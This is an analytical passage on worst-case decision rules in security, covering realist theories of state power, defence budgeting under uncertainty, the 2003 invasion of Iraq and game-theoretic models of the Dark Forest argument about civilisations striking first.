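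Brañas-Garza and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,500 people, chosen to represent the Spanish population. Participants were in groups of five, and each had 5 euros in a safe that a thief might empty. Members could pay to make the safe more secure, but this helped only if their payments together reached a threshold of either 5 or 10 euros. Some participants knew the exact odds of theft and of each threshold, while others had only vague information about one or both. A model of players who follow the worst-case rule predicted the largest payments when both were vague, but vagueness made no difference to how much people paid.

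This result doesn't contradict the theory about rivals, because the vagueness was about the thief and the threshold, not what the other members would do. Risk-averse people paid less and also expected the others to pay little, a finding closer to the stag hunt. Low trust seems to have mattered more to them than imprecise odds.

### Whether states should assume the worst

Realists in international relations hold that states have to look after themselves because nobody else will. They disagree about how much power this requires. Offensive realists, such as John Mearsheimer, argue that a great power is safest when it has as much power over its rivals as it can get. Defensive realists think it usually needs only enough power to be secure, and that seeking more can make it less secure.

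In *Dueling Realisms* (1997), Brooks traces this dispute to a disagreement about uncertainty. Some realists think the mere possibility of conflict determines what states do, while others think its probability does. Brooks compares the first view to minimax. Its proponents argue that war can destroy a state completely, that no state can be certain what another intends or whether those intentions will last, and that a state can count only on its own defences for protection.

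Brooks replies that none of this forces a rational state to ignore probabilities. Preparing for every possible attack uses money that could have strengthened the economy, which will have to fund the state's defence later. Technology and geography can make conquest much less likely, so a state separated from its rivals by a sea or a mountain range may reasonably spend less on defence. In his account, defensive realists favour a preventive attack only when a rising rival is likely enough to turn aggressive, because such wars are risky and costly.

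However, assuming the worst does not by itself give a state reason to expand. Brooks's main example of a worst-case theorist is Kenneth Waltz, who expected states to match their rivals' strength. Yet Rudloff (2013), in *Offensive Realism, Defensive Realism, and the Role of Constraints*, treats Waltz as the main source of defensive realism. These descriptions are compatible because a state that fears only its own weakness has reason to gather power without limit, but it has reason to stop if it also fears how others will respond to its strength.

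States have good historical grounds for that second fear. Jervis notes that single dominant powers, such as Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany, have waged most of the great campaigns of conquest, and that coalitions have usually fought to stop them. Such coalitions can collapse, as three did before Napoleon lost, but their members share an interest in preventing any state from dominating them all. Even successful aggression creates lasting mistrust. After 1871, Bismarck wanted other powers to help him preserve the peace, but his earlier wars had made them reluctant to believe him.

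Expanding to control one danger can also expose a state to others, because it then has more to defend. The British politician Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found another region that Britain supposedly had to guard because it protected the gateways of India, and that these gateways kept moving further from India.

Critics of worst-case planning also argue that states can learn something about each other's intentions. Jervis suggests that a state can show its peaceful aims by buying weapons useful only for defence. It can also accept inspections, and it can divide a large agreement into small steps so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Offensive realists answer that a friendly government may change its mind or lose power. Jervis accepts that leaders cannot bind their successors, but inspections would at least give warning. Small steps should appeal even to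 a state that plans for the worst, because they raise its lowest payoff.

Trust is also dangerous, because a state that relies on probabilities can get them badly wrong. Many British leaders thought that an overreaction to Germany had helped cause the First World War, so they were inclined to treat Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Jervis says the resulting policy "helped destroy Europe", though it would have suited a Germany content with its position.

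### What major powers have done

Individual cases rarely settle whether a state acted out of ambition or fear. Historians still argue about which of the two led Germany to war in 1914. Rudloff tried to avoid guessing at motives by asking what limits a state's pursuit of power. An offensive state gets as much power as its resources allow, so it should pursue more when its economy grows. A defensive state stops once it has the security it needs, so it should pursue more power when its rivals become stronger.

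He tested these predictions on nine major powers between 1820 and 2000, leaving out 1917 to 1945. He measured the threat to a state by the military spending of all the other major powers, and looked at whether it then raised its own spending, joined or left alliances, or entered conflicts. Neither theory fitted the period as a whole, but defensive realism did better within shorter periods:

- Before 1917, when the yearly rise in other powers' spending was a billion dollars larger, the rise in a state's own spending was about 28 million dollars larger. Stronger economic growth went with smaller increases, the opposite of what offensive realism predicts.
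- In the same period, the predicted chance that a state would join an alliance in a given year rose from 15% to 76% between the smallest and largest changes in threat.
- After 1945, states were less likely to leave alliances when the threat grew, but they were also less likely to join new ones, which neither theory expects.

Neither theory explained when states entered conflicts, although one alternative measure gave defensive realism some support before 1917. This result matters most for whether fear leads to attack, and it suggests that the link is weak or the measures are poor. The measure of threat includes allies' spending, so a larger British army after 1945 counts as a threat to the United States. The missing years also include Germany's and Japan's conquests of the 1930s and 1940s, among the strongest cases for offensive realism. The test can't show whether any government was planning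 for the worst, because a state maximizing expected utility would also arm against a stronger rival.

### A defence budget for a planner who doubts the estimates

A planner who doubts their estimates of the danger might spend much more on defence. *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2015) studies a planner who must divide a country's resources between consumption and two kinds of forces. High-technology forces, with precision weapons and good intelligence, usually keep losses low but may fail disastrously. Large traditional forces tend to suffer higher losses but are better at preventing a catastrophe.

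The planner estimates how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. It sets the lowest expected utility it will accept, then looks for the budget that keeps expected utility above this floor under the largest errors in those estimates. Planning for the worst case among all errors up to that size gives the same budget. The first column of the table shows how far below the best available result the planner will let expected utility fall, expressed as a loss of consumption.

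| Loss the planner will accept | Share of resources spent on defence | Of which traditional forces | Errors it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 3.8% | None |
| 5% | 12.4% | 6.6% | 18% |
| 10% | 17.4% | 10.3% | 39% |
| 20% | 33.5% | 22.1% | 107% |

If the original estimates are right, moving from the first budget to the second costs the equivalent of 0.5% of consumption, and moving to the last costs about 13%. Ben-Gad and colleagues invented the figures to illustrate the method and chose a dangerous situation, so the direction of the results matters more than their size.

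The direction of the result depends on an assumption that removes the security dilemma. In the model, more spending of either kind always makes an attack less likely, even in the planner's worst case. The rival never mistakes defensive preparations for preparations to attack.

In a simpler example, an unarmed state has up to a 30% chance of being attacked and would lose 50 in an attack. Arms would cost 5 and reduce that loss to 30. If arming doesn't make an attack more likely, it lowers the state's worst average loss from 15 to 14, so a worst-case planner would arm. But if arming might alarm the rival and raise the chance of attack to 40%, the worst average loss with arms would be 17, and the planner would stay unarmed. Like the farmer at the dam, the state holds back because it is unsure what its own action would cause.

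The kind of forces a state buys also matters. Ben-Gad and colleagues compare high-technology forces to France's Maginot Line, a chain of forts that held off most direct attacks in 1940 but could not stop the German army from going around it. A planner worried about such failures would put most of its extra money into tanks, planes and artillery. But forts are Jervis's clearest example of a defence that threatens nobody. Heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were among the few weapons that most governments at the disarmament conferences between the wars agreed were especially useful for attack. To protect itself against errors in its own model, the planner would therefore buy the weapons most likely to frighten its neighbours.

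## The 2003 invasion of Iraq as worst-case reasoning

In March 2003, the United States, Britain and several allies invaded Iraq, which had not attacked them. They said that Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, had chemical and biological weapons, wanted nuclear ones, and might let terrorists have them. They found no such weapons. People often cite the invasion as an example of planning for the worst. It is an extreme form of control, because it removed the Iraqi government and all of its options.

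### The case for acting early

International law traditionally allowed a state to strike first only if an attack was imminent, and lawyers usually looked for visible signs, such as an army preparing to attack. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the White House's September 2002 National Security Strategy, argued that this test was out of date. It said that terrorists and "rogue states" could hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without warning, and that the threat of retaliation would not deter people who were willing to die. The United States would therefore act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of an attack. In his introduction to the strategy, President George W. Bush wrote that America would act against such threats "before they are fully formed".

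A year after the invasion, British prime minister Tony Blair made the argument more openly in *This may be the law, but should it be?* (Blair, 2004). He accepted that if Britain had held back, Saddam might never have used such weapons and terrorists might never have obtained them. "But do we want to take the risk?" he asked, and said he did not.

This is close to the worst-case rule, because Blair admitted that waiting might have turned out well but based his decision on the bad outcome. Other parts of the official case sound more like expected utility. According to the strategy, a greater threat makes a stronger case for action, which is equally true if each harm is multiplied by its probability. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, give the example of an attack that would kill 500,000 people and has a 1% chance of happening each year. That is an average of 5,000 deaths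 a year, which could justify drastic action without any worst-case rule. Blair had also made a confident forecast in January 2003, rather than declining to give odds, when he said it was "a matter of time" before terrorism and these weapons came together unless governments acted.

### A suspect who has to prove innocence

Stern and Wiener compare the official case for the war to the precautionary principle, which environmental regulators use when the evidence of a danger is incomplete. Strong versions require a company to show that its product is safe, rather than the regulator to show that it is harmful. American and British officials similarly argued that Iraq had to prove it had no banned weapons. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, made this argument central to his speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

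On 7 March, Britain, the United States and Spain proposed a resolution with a deadline of 17 March. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003* explains that Iraq would have failed its final test unless the Security Council concluded by then that it was cooperating fully, so Iraq would also have failed if the Council reached no conclusion.

Under the worst-case rule, the hostile model stayed in the set until Iraq could remove it, and Iraq had hardly any way to do so. Stern and Wiener point out that people would have suspected Saddam of having more weapons if he had handed some over, and accused him of stonewalling if he had denied having any. When inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002 and found nothing, American intelligence agencies were not persuaded. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, later complained that the Bush administration had treated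 "unaccounted for" as if it meant "existing".

In *Risk assessment, policy-making and the limits of knowledge*, McLean, Patterson and Williams object that this applies the precautionary principle loosely. In environmental policy, the principle also requires regulators to consider alternatives and keep their response in proportion to the danger, and it does not aim for zero risk. The case for invading Iraq included the principle's shift in the burden of proof but not these limits.

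### What the search found

After the invasion, the US government's Iraq Survey Group searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had essentially destroyed its banned weapons soon after the Gulf War of 1991 and had closed its last biological weapons plant by 1996. A commission appointed by Bush concluded that American agencies had been "dead wrong". The group did find some violations. Blair pointed to undeclared laboratories and to teams of weapons scientists that Iraq had kept together, and quoted the group's former head, David Kay, who thought Iraq had clearly broken the UN's terms.

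The analysts had reasons to be pessimistic. Stern and Wiener cite a list of 11 occasions since 1949 when a country's weapons programme turned out to be more advanced than analysts had believed, and two of them involved Iraq. The attacks of September 11, 2001 had just shown how much harm could come from underestimating a threat. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, argued that analysts also protect themselves by giving bleak forecasts, because few people complain when a predicted disaster fails to happen. If analysts' best estimate is already close to the worst case, a leader who plans for the worst case around that estimate counts the same pessimism twice.

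The absence of weapons doesn't prove that the decision was unreasonable when the leaders made it. An internal CIA analysis found that the pre-war assessment had been reasonable given the information available. However, a Senate committee found that most of the main judgments in the October 2002 intelligence report were overstated or unsupported, and that the agencies had not properly explained their uncertainty to policymakers. So the leaders may not have known how uncertain the intelligence was.

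### Attacking a rival that may not be arming

A state can have good reason to attack on weak evidence even if it never plans for the worst case. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power happen because a rival chooses to invest in its military, whereas an older theory attributes preventive wars to a rival's rapid economic growth. If others can see that investment, the threat of a preventive war deters the rival and peace prevails. If they can't, the rival may be tempted to arm in secret, and its opponent, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

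A game simpler than theirs shows how this works. Suppose the stronger state loses 10 if it attacks and 50 if its rival finishes arming. The rival loses 5 by arming and gains 20 if it finishes. If the stronger state can see what its rival is doing, it attacks only if the rival arms, so the rival doesn't arm.

If the stronger state cannot see whether its rival is arming, neither side can act predictably. The rival would arm if it were sure of being left alone, and would save its money if it were sure of being attacked. In equilibrium, the rival arms 20% of the time and the stronger state attacks 75% of the time, so four attacks in five hit a rival that is not arming. If an attack cost only 5, the rival would arm just 10% of the time, and nine attacks in ten would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro similarly find in their own model that states are more likely to launch preventive wars against rivals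 that are not arming when such wars are more effective. They illustrate the theory with Iraq, where a very powerful state attacked a much weaker one on ambiguous evidence.

In this game, a state that followed the worst-case rule would always attack, because it could lose 50 by waiting and only 10 by attacking. A rival that understood this would never arm, so every attack would be unnecessary. The rule therefore makes mistaken attacks more common, but they also happen without it.

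### The worst case of invading

The game treats the losses from attacking as known. Stern and Wiener mainly criticise the American and British governments for focusing on how badly waiting could turn out and neglecting how badly an invasion could. An invasion could bring al-Qaida new recruits and distract the United States from Afghanistan, Iran and North Korea. It could also spread the weapons it was meant to seize. Scholars at the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, had warned in 2002 that a state under attack might use its weapons before it lost them or give them to terrorists. Looters did take 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had sealed and asked the Americans to guard.

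The British government had heard some of these warnings. The Independent's *War unleashed terrorism. Some misjudgement* reports that Blair received intelligence that a war would increase the risk of terrorism, but left it out of his published dossier.

Forecasts of the cost were also available. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2002 that a war would cost the United States between $99 billion and $1.9 trillion over a decade, depending mainly on how long the fighting and occupation lasted. Davis and colleagues expected the war to cost $125 billion and kill about 35,000 people over some 30 years, and argued that containing Saddam would cost more. A later study by Wallsten and Kosec estimated that the war had cost about $268 billion and killed about 32,000 people by 2005.

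To see what the worst-case rule recommends when a government applies it to every option, suppose that containing an armed Iraq would mean a loss of 50, containing an unarmed one a loss of 0, and invading a loss of 20. These numbers are invented. The government could also let inspectors finish their work, with a loss of 2 for the delay, and invade only if they found weapons. Suppose too that the inspectors would find any weapons that existed.

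| What the government cannot rule out | Contain Iraq | Invade now | Inspect, and invade if Iraq is armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq is certainly armed | 50 | 20 | 22 |
| Iraq is 80% likely to be armed, but no more | 40 | 20 | 18 |
| Iraq is certainly armed, and invading would spread its weapons, at a total cost of 60 | 50 | 60 | 62 |

Each entry is an option's largest average loss, so the best option under the rule is the one with the lowest number in its row. That option is invading at once in the first row, which represents the official case, and containment in the third.

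The third row seems closer to what the two governments said they believed. As Stern and Wiener point out, an invasion was most likely to spread weapons if Iraq really had them and Saddam was willing to share them. These were the same assumptions that made containment frightening. If a government could rule nothing out, either option might end with terrorists using Iraqi weapons, and invading would add the losses of a war. The worst-case rule supports an invasion only if the government is fairly sure that invading would prevent the disaster. The farmer had to be similarly confident before she tried to seize the dam.

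Runciman (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle*, argues that the principle contradicts itself because people can use it to argue both for more care and for less. He notes that Blair urged the public to guard against future disaster while insisting that it was "not a time to err on the side of caution". The worst-case rule avoids this contradiction by giving each option a single score, but people can recreate the problem by scoring only one option.

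The United States could also hedge with missile defences and preparations to limit the harm from an attack, both of which were part of the White House strategy. Stern and Wiener add that vaccines and stronger buildings would help with epidemics and accidents. These measures work whether or not Iraq has weapons, but they would do little to limit the damage from a nuclear explosion, so a worst-case planner might still want control.

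### Whether to wait for the inspectors

Nobody knew what would happen with or without an invasion, as supporters of the war could point out, but the economist John Quiggin (2004) argues in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* that this ignorance counts more heavily against invading than against waiting. Any estimate leaves out possibilities that nobody has thought of, and because surprises are usually unpleasant, estimates tend to be too optimistic, especially for options that people understand poorly. The results of a war are very hard to predict, whereas those of waiting a few months are fairly easy to describe, since the threat either grows or fades. The official reasons for not waiting, which Quiggin considers trivial, were that troops could not invade in the summer heat and that a delay until autumn would keep them on standby in Kuwait for too long.

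A commenter on Quiggin's article objected that Bush saw the dangerous unknown in the status quo, because of a possible link between Saddam's weapons and terrorists. Another commenter gave what seems a better argument for waiting, that a government can always start a war later but cannot undo one it has started. Central banks that doubt their instruments have a similar reason to move gradually.

The worst-case rule can undervalue this freedom to decide later. Using the figures in the first two rows of the table, a government that maximizes expected utility would inspect first if it thought the probability that Iraq was armed was between about 7% and 90%. A worst-case government that cannot rule out a 100% probability that Iraq is armed gains nothing from inspections, because in its worst case they find weapons and it invades later anyway.

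The head of the CIA had told Bush that the case for finding weapons was a "slam dunk". A government maximizing expected utility would also have refused to wait if it was more than 90% sure that Iraq had weapons, so we can't tell from the refusal which rule the leaders were following.

The strongest defence of acting early is that waiting could lead to a worse war years later. Kenneth Pollack, whom Stern and Wiener quote, thought the choice was between war now, with significant costs, and war later, with costs that might be "unimaginable". On the day Parliament voted, AP's *Blair Rallies Lawmakers Ahead of Vote on Iraq* reported Blair's similar warning that backing away would make future conflicts "infinitely worse".

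Runciman gives a more careful version of the argument, although he doubts that Blair's government could have defended it in public. Nobody could say whether al-Qaida was more likely to get nuclear weapons from Iraq, North Korea or Pakistan. But a war with Iraq was clearly less dangerous than a war with either of the others, and Saddam was weaker than he might be in five or ten years. This argument can succeed under the worst-case rule. If long containment might let Iraq build nuclear weapons, raising containment's possible cost from 50 to 80, invading would be the best option even in the third row of the table.

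However, it is a reason to fight within a few years, not to stop inspections in March. Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament, shows that Blair offered members only two options: to bring the troops home or to "hold firm". He later argued that inspectors could have stayed, but that Saddam would not have cooperated after watching the United States and Britain back down. This is a real disadvantage of waiting, though it would have been smaller if the two countries had kept their troops in place and set a later deadline. Stern and Wiener also warn that Pollack's reasoning would allow attacks on countries that have no weapons, based on guesses about their plans.

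### Preventive war in the laboratory

Pollack assumes that a state may attack because it expects its rival to grow stronger. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested this with a game between a rising player and a declining one. In each of two stages, the rising player proposes how to divide a prize worth 1, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight in either stage cancels any earlier agreement and ends the game. The winner takes both stages' prizes, and each player pays $C$ for fighting. The declining player would probably win a fight in the first stage but probably lose one in the second.

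If $P_1$ is the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage, theory predicts war when

$$2P_1 - C > 1$$

The left side is what the declining player expects from fighting immediately. The right side is the most the rising player can hand over in the first stage. If $P_1$ is 0.8 and $C$ is 0.3, fighting gives the declining player an average of 1.3 and the rising player 0.1. Both would prefer a peaceful division of 1.5 and 0.5, but this requires the rising player to hand over at least 0.5 in the second stage, when it no longer has any reason to.

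Abbink and colleagues compared this situation with versions in which theory predicts peace, either because the odds and costs are different or because the rising player can make a binding promise. Wars were less common in those versions, but by much less than theory predicts. Players also fought less when they could message each other first or played repeatedly with the same partner. War was more likely when fighting was cheap. When fighting was very expensive, wars almost disappeared as long as the rising player offered as much as it could in the first stage.

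Because the players knew all the odds, the game did not test the worst-case rule. Only the declining player could start a fight, so nobody attacked out of fear of being attacked, as states may in a security dilemma. Some players chose control simply because they did not trust a stronger rival to keep its promises. The results for binding promises suggest that inspections may reduce the temptation to attack if they make it harder to break a promise not to arm.

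### Other explanations of the invasion

The leaders may have had other motives. According to Stern and Wiener, Jervis thought the danger from Iraq was too remote to justify a war even if the intelligence had been right. He found the invasion easier to understand as an attempt to spread democracy in the Middle East. Others have suggested that it was meant to frighten other hostile states or to secure oil. Blair maintained that removing Saddam could not have justified the war by itself and that the main aim was to enforce UN resolutions on Iraq's weapons.

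Fear may also have changed the leaders' estimates rather than their decision rule. People tend to overestimate the chance of a disaster when they can easily recall a similar one, and the attacks of September 11 were recent and vivid. A government that maximized expected utility could easily have made the same choice if it overestimated the chance of disaster.

The worst case that mattered most may also have been political. Blair described being warned of an attack on Heathrow and asked how forgiving people would be if he ignored such a warning and it proved right. Runciman points out that a major attack after a warning could end a politician's career or even destroy a party. A leader who wants to avoid blame has a reason to act on weak evidence, even when doing so isn't best for the country.

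Runciman also reports that Blair, when asked in private why he had chosen Saddam, liked to answer, "Because we can." This suggests the leaders chose Iraq partly because they expected to win easily, and a worst-case planner would also need that confidence.

The invaders' conduct after they won is harder to reconcile with fear of the weapons. A government whose worst case was terrorists obtaining these weapons should have made guarding suspected sites a priority. Quiggin thinks the invaders' careless treatment of the sites makes it plausible that the leaders knew their case was weak and wanted to start the war before it collapsed. Poor planning could also explain the carelessness. The journalist James Fallows found no evidence that Bush and his closest advisers had ever systematically discussed the trade-offs of invading. If they never did, they were not following the worst-case rule, which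 requires comparing the worst results of each option.

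## Whether to strike first when others may be watching

According to the Dark Forest argument, a civilisation that detects another should destroy it at once. The name comes from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, which compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters. They keep quiet because anyone who makes a noise is likely to be shot. Some people use the idea to explain why nobody has found signs of life elsewhere in a universe with so many planets.

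The Dark Forest argument rests on the assumptions that every civilisation wants above all to survive, and that civilisations keep growing while the supply of matter doesn't. Civilisations light years apart also cannot be sure of each other's intentions, and a weak one may quickly overtake a strong one, so a harmless neighbour could become deadly before anyone noticed. This is the purest form of the claim that fear of the worst justifies removing others, because the neighbour only has to exist. The governments that invaded Iraq at least claimed to have evidence of weapons.

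### Two civilisations that cannot talk

In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) give a reason to think that talking would not help. People can learn an unknown language by watching how others use it in a shared setting. Civilisations that only exchange signals have no such setting, so neither could work out what the other's messages meant. The paper concludes that contact could lead to a Hobbesian trap, the spiral of fear that can also make states attack each other. It treats the location of another civilisation as dangerous information.

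As with states, both sides can fall into the trap without either planning for the worst case. Fear pushes them towards the risk-dominant strategy, which in a simple symmetric game is the option that does better against an opponent who is as likely to attack as not.

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated two civilisations that know each other's location, with nobody else to see an attack. The stronger one may soon be overtaken, but for now its attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target. When attacking carried no penalty, the stronger civilisation always attacked. When attacking carried a moral penalty equal to a tenth of the loss from being destroyed, it never attacked a rival it knew to be rational and equally scrupulous. But if it thought the rival had an even chance of having no scruples, and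 was fairly sure of being overtaken, it attacked up to 23% of the time. The margin of error was nearly 25 percentage points, so only the direction of this last result means much.

These civilisations maximise expected utility, and almost any agent would accept the control offered by a strike that is free, always succeeds and has no witnesses. The simulation shows that a small moral penalty can prevent many attacks, but it can't show whether fear of the consequences would prevent them.

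### Survivors and witnesses

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, argues that an attacker would face many risks. Even if a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. An attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived, and the victim might have built distant habitats or colonies by then. Other civilisations might also see the attack and decide that they couldn't live near the attacker. The target could even be a decoy set up by an advanced civilisation to expose aggressors.

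Korhonen supposes that the attacker escapes punishment only if it finds every important target, hits them all, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, and has no unseen neighbour able and willing to respond. If it is 95% sure of each, its chance of being punished is

$$1-0.95^4 \approx 0.185$$

At 90% each, the chance is 34%. Korhonen suggests, based on what seems to deter nuclear powers, that an expected loss of 1% to 10% of everything a civilisation has may be enough to prevent an attack.

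This calculation assumes that every failure brings punishment, which probably overstates the danger of attacking. It also leaves out the danger of not attacking. A civilisation that thought its neighbour 30% likely to destroy it one day might prefer the 18.5% risk of attacking, and a worst-case planner who couldn't rule out certain destruction would prefer it by a wide margin.

Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from unseen neighbours. If we observed one civilisation nearby, there would probably be many more that we hadn't observed, and something might be keeping them from attacking us. If both sides assumed that the other was unlikely to attack, they would avoid the trap of striking first out of fear. This could reassure a civilisation that relies on probabilities, but a worst-case planner would need grounds to rule out an attack altogether.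 The reassurance also depends on why the others haven't attacked. If they simply haven't noticed us, contact could prompt an attack.

### A neighbour in view and others out of sight

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of this decision and found that ten assume a complete list of players. In one of the other six, Chao Yu argued in 2015 that hiding is safer than shooting because a shot may lead more dangerous hunters to the shooter. Navarro and Pereau draw games from Liu's novels in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*. In one game, staying hidden is always best. In another, many civilisations have discovered a planet that any of them can destroy, but each would rather another did it. If each would lose a tenth as much by attacking as it would gain from the planet's destruction, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 90% as their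 number grows.

Dam's own model has an agent, V, that wants to survive for as long as possible. V has located a neighbour, U, and must choose whether to strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither. V keeps to its choice for a first step and $n$ later steps. It can never be sure that it has found everyone nearby, and an agent it has missed may attack V, destroy U or help V, either in response to V's choice or regardless of it. No attack is certain to succeed, and nobody attacks V in the first step. Dam scores each choice by the average number of steps that V is alive to begin.

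In Dam's main example, V knows that U will attack it in every later step. V has a 90% chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks. U's attacks succeed 99% of the time and V's strikes 90% of the time. With two later steps and no unseen agent acting, V's prospects are as follows.

| | There for the first step | There for the second | There for the third | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
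| Strike | 1 | 0.9 | 0.730 | 2.63 |
| Do neither | 1 | 0.9 | 0.008 | 1.91 |

If V strikes, U has only a 10% chance of surviving to attack. If V does neither, U attacks and almost certainly destroys it.

Dam then asks how likely unseen agents can be to act before this answer stops being safe. Striking is the better choice in expectation, whatever else V believes, exactly when

$$w \le \frac{m}{m+a(n-1)}$$

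Here $w$ is the probability V assigns to an unseen agent acting, $m$ is the expected number of steps V gains by striking if no unseen agent acts, and $a$ is the probability that V survives a step in which nobody attacks. In the example, $m$ is 0.722 and $a(n-1)$ is 0.9, so $w$ can be at most 0.445.

The proof is short. Unless V knows that a course would itself destroy it, that course always gives V more than $1+a$ steps. No course can give more than $1+a+a(n-1)$, because V's chance of being there after the first step is never above $a$. Unseen agents can therefore make striking worse than doing neither by at most $a(n-1)$. Striking is still better on average if

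$$(1-w)\,m \ge w\,a(n-1)$$

which rearranges to the threshold. Dam also shows that for any higher $w$, some belief about the unseen agents makes doing neither the better choice.

The same formula applies to any two courses of action that V doesn't know to be fatal. Since $m$ is always smaller than $a(n-1)$, the threshold is always below one half. So if there is an even chance that one of the unseen agents will act, V can't justify striking or refraining without taking them into account.

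| Later steps | Threshold if unseen agents may help V | Threshold if they never help V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The first threshold falls because a powerful helper could make V almost certain to survive every later step, which could be worth nearly 0.9 of a step for each step added. The advantage of striking levels off at about 7.3 steps because, without help, V would probably not last long even if nobody attacked it.

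Striking can still be the right choice when the chance is above the threshold. To reverse the answer, V has to hold the specific belief that unseen agents will destroy U at once, then help V if it did nothing and kill V if it struck. Suppose instead that the only unseen agent is a witness who kills V for striking and otherwise leaves everyone alone. With two later steps, V should still strike unless the witness is more than about 98.9% likely to act, because U will almost certainly kill V if V doesn't strike. The threshold of 0.445 is the limit up to which V can trust the argument for striking without assuming anything about the unseen agents. V may know enough about them to trust it further.

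Unseen agents may also unintentionally reward a strike. In another of Dam's examples, U is harmless, but a strong hostile agent has located V and has one attack to use. If V strikes U, it reveals itself to a weak hostile agent, which attacks before the strong one does. The strong agent is then less likely to find V still there, so it uses its attack elsewhere. V expects to be there for 4.87 of seven steps after striking, compared with 1.97 after doing neither.

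### What the worst-case rule recommends

Dam does not work out what a worst-case planner would do in this model, but an answer follows from the proof. Whatever V chooses, it is there for the first step and has a probability $a$ of being there for the second, so its expected number of steps is at least $1+a$, or 1.9 in the example.

For each course, V must allow for a world in which an unseen agent attacks at the first opportunity, with a chance of success arbitrarily close to 1. V's expected steps can then fall arbitrarily close to 1.9, though never to it, so V can count on no more than that. This holds whether V strikes, collaborates or does neither, and whether U is an aggressor or a friend. The strict worst-case rule therefore ranks all three courses equally. It rejects only a course that V knows to be fatal, which gives V a single step.

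So the rule supports neither the Dark Forest argument nor restraint here. The worst case is too bad to guide the choice, as with hypotheses under which an infra-Bayesian agent is doomed whatever it does.

The tie disappears if V can put any upper limit below 100% on the chance that an unseen agent acts. For a case with two later steps, the table gives the lower limit on V's expected steps. The figures are the same whether V knows that U is an aggressor or merely cannot rule it out.

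| Highest chance that an unseen agent acts | Strike | Collaborate or do neither |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (a complete list of players) | 2.630 | 1.908 |
| 50% | 2.265 | 1.904 |
| 99% | 1.907 | 1.900 |
| 100% | 1.900 | 1.900 |

With a complete list of players, the worst-case rule agrees with the Dark Forest argument. It still favours striking when V can rule out only a chance above 99%, far above Dam's threshold of 0.445. Dam's threshold is lower because Dam compares striking and restraint under the same belief, so V must consider that unseen agents might punish a strike and reward restraint. The worst-case rule judges each option under its own worst belief, so restraint gets no credit for possible rewards, and an agent that might punish a strike counts for no more than one that might punish restraint.

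A worst-case planner therefore holds back for fear of witnesses only if it knows something about them. If V knew that they would punish strikes and nothing else, it would hold back when it couldn't rule out a chance of punishment above about 98.9%. Even then, holding back would gain it less than a hundredth of a step.

### What would settle the question

Dam makes an exception for an agent with only one course that it doesn't know to be fatal, since it should obviously take that one. In the model, a course counts as fatal only if V has observed that the course itself would destroy it. A defender of the Dark Forest therefore can't invoke the exception by arguing that leaving a neighbour alive is fatal. Even leaving a known aggressor alive doesn't count as fatal, because its attacks may fail or somebody else may destroy it first.

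V can reach firmer conclusions if it knows more about the unseen agents. If they never help it and act the same way whatever it does, V knows that striking the aggressor is at least as good as doing neither. Delay also helps, because a distant agent cannot respond quickly. Over six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.525 if no response can arrive before the third later step, and to 0.768 if none can arrive before the fifth. But V can never be certain that it hasn't missed a closer one.

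Over a long period, the case for working with a reliable partner withstands more doubt than the case for striking an aggressor. Suppose U returns V's collaboration, and V is then certain to survive each later step unless somebody attacks. Over sixty later steps, the threshold for collaborating, compared with doing neither, is 0.459, while the same formula gives a threshold of only about 0.12 for striking the aggressor. If unseen agents never help V, the threshold for collaborating rises to 0.85, while the threshold for striking stays below one half.

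Some of the model's simplifications favour striking. Striking doesn't harm V unless it proves fatal to V, and V cares only about its own survival, so U's destruction doesn't count as a loss. Kuusela and Roy's results suggest that even a small concern for the neighbour could change the answer. Dam also assumes that unseen agents might help V but doesn't explain why they would. Over long periods, this possibility weakens the case for striking more than anything else does.
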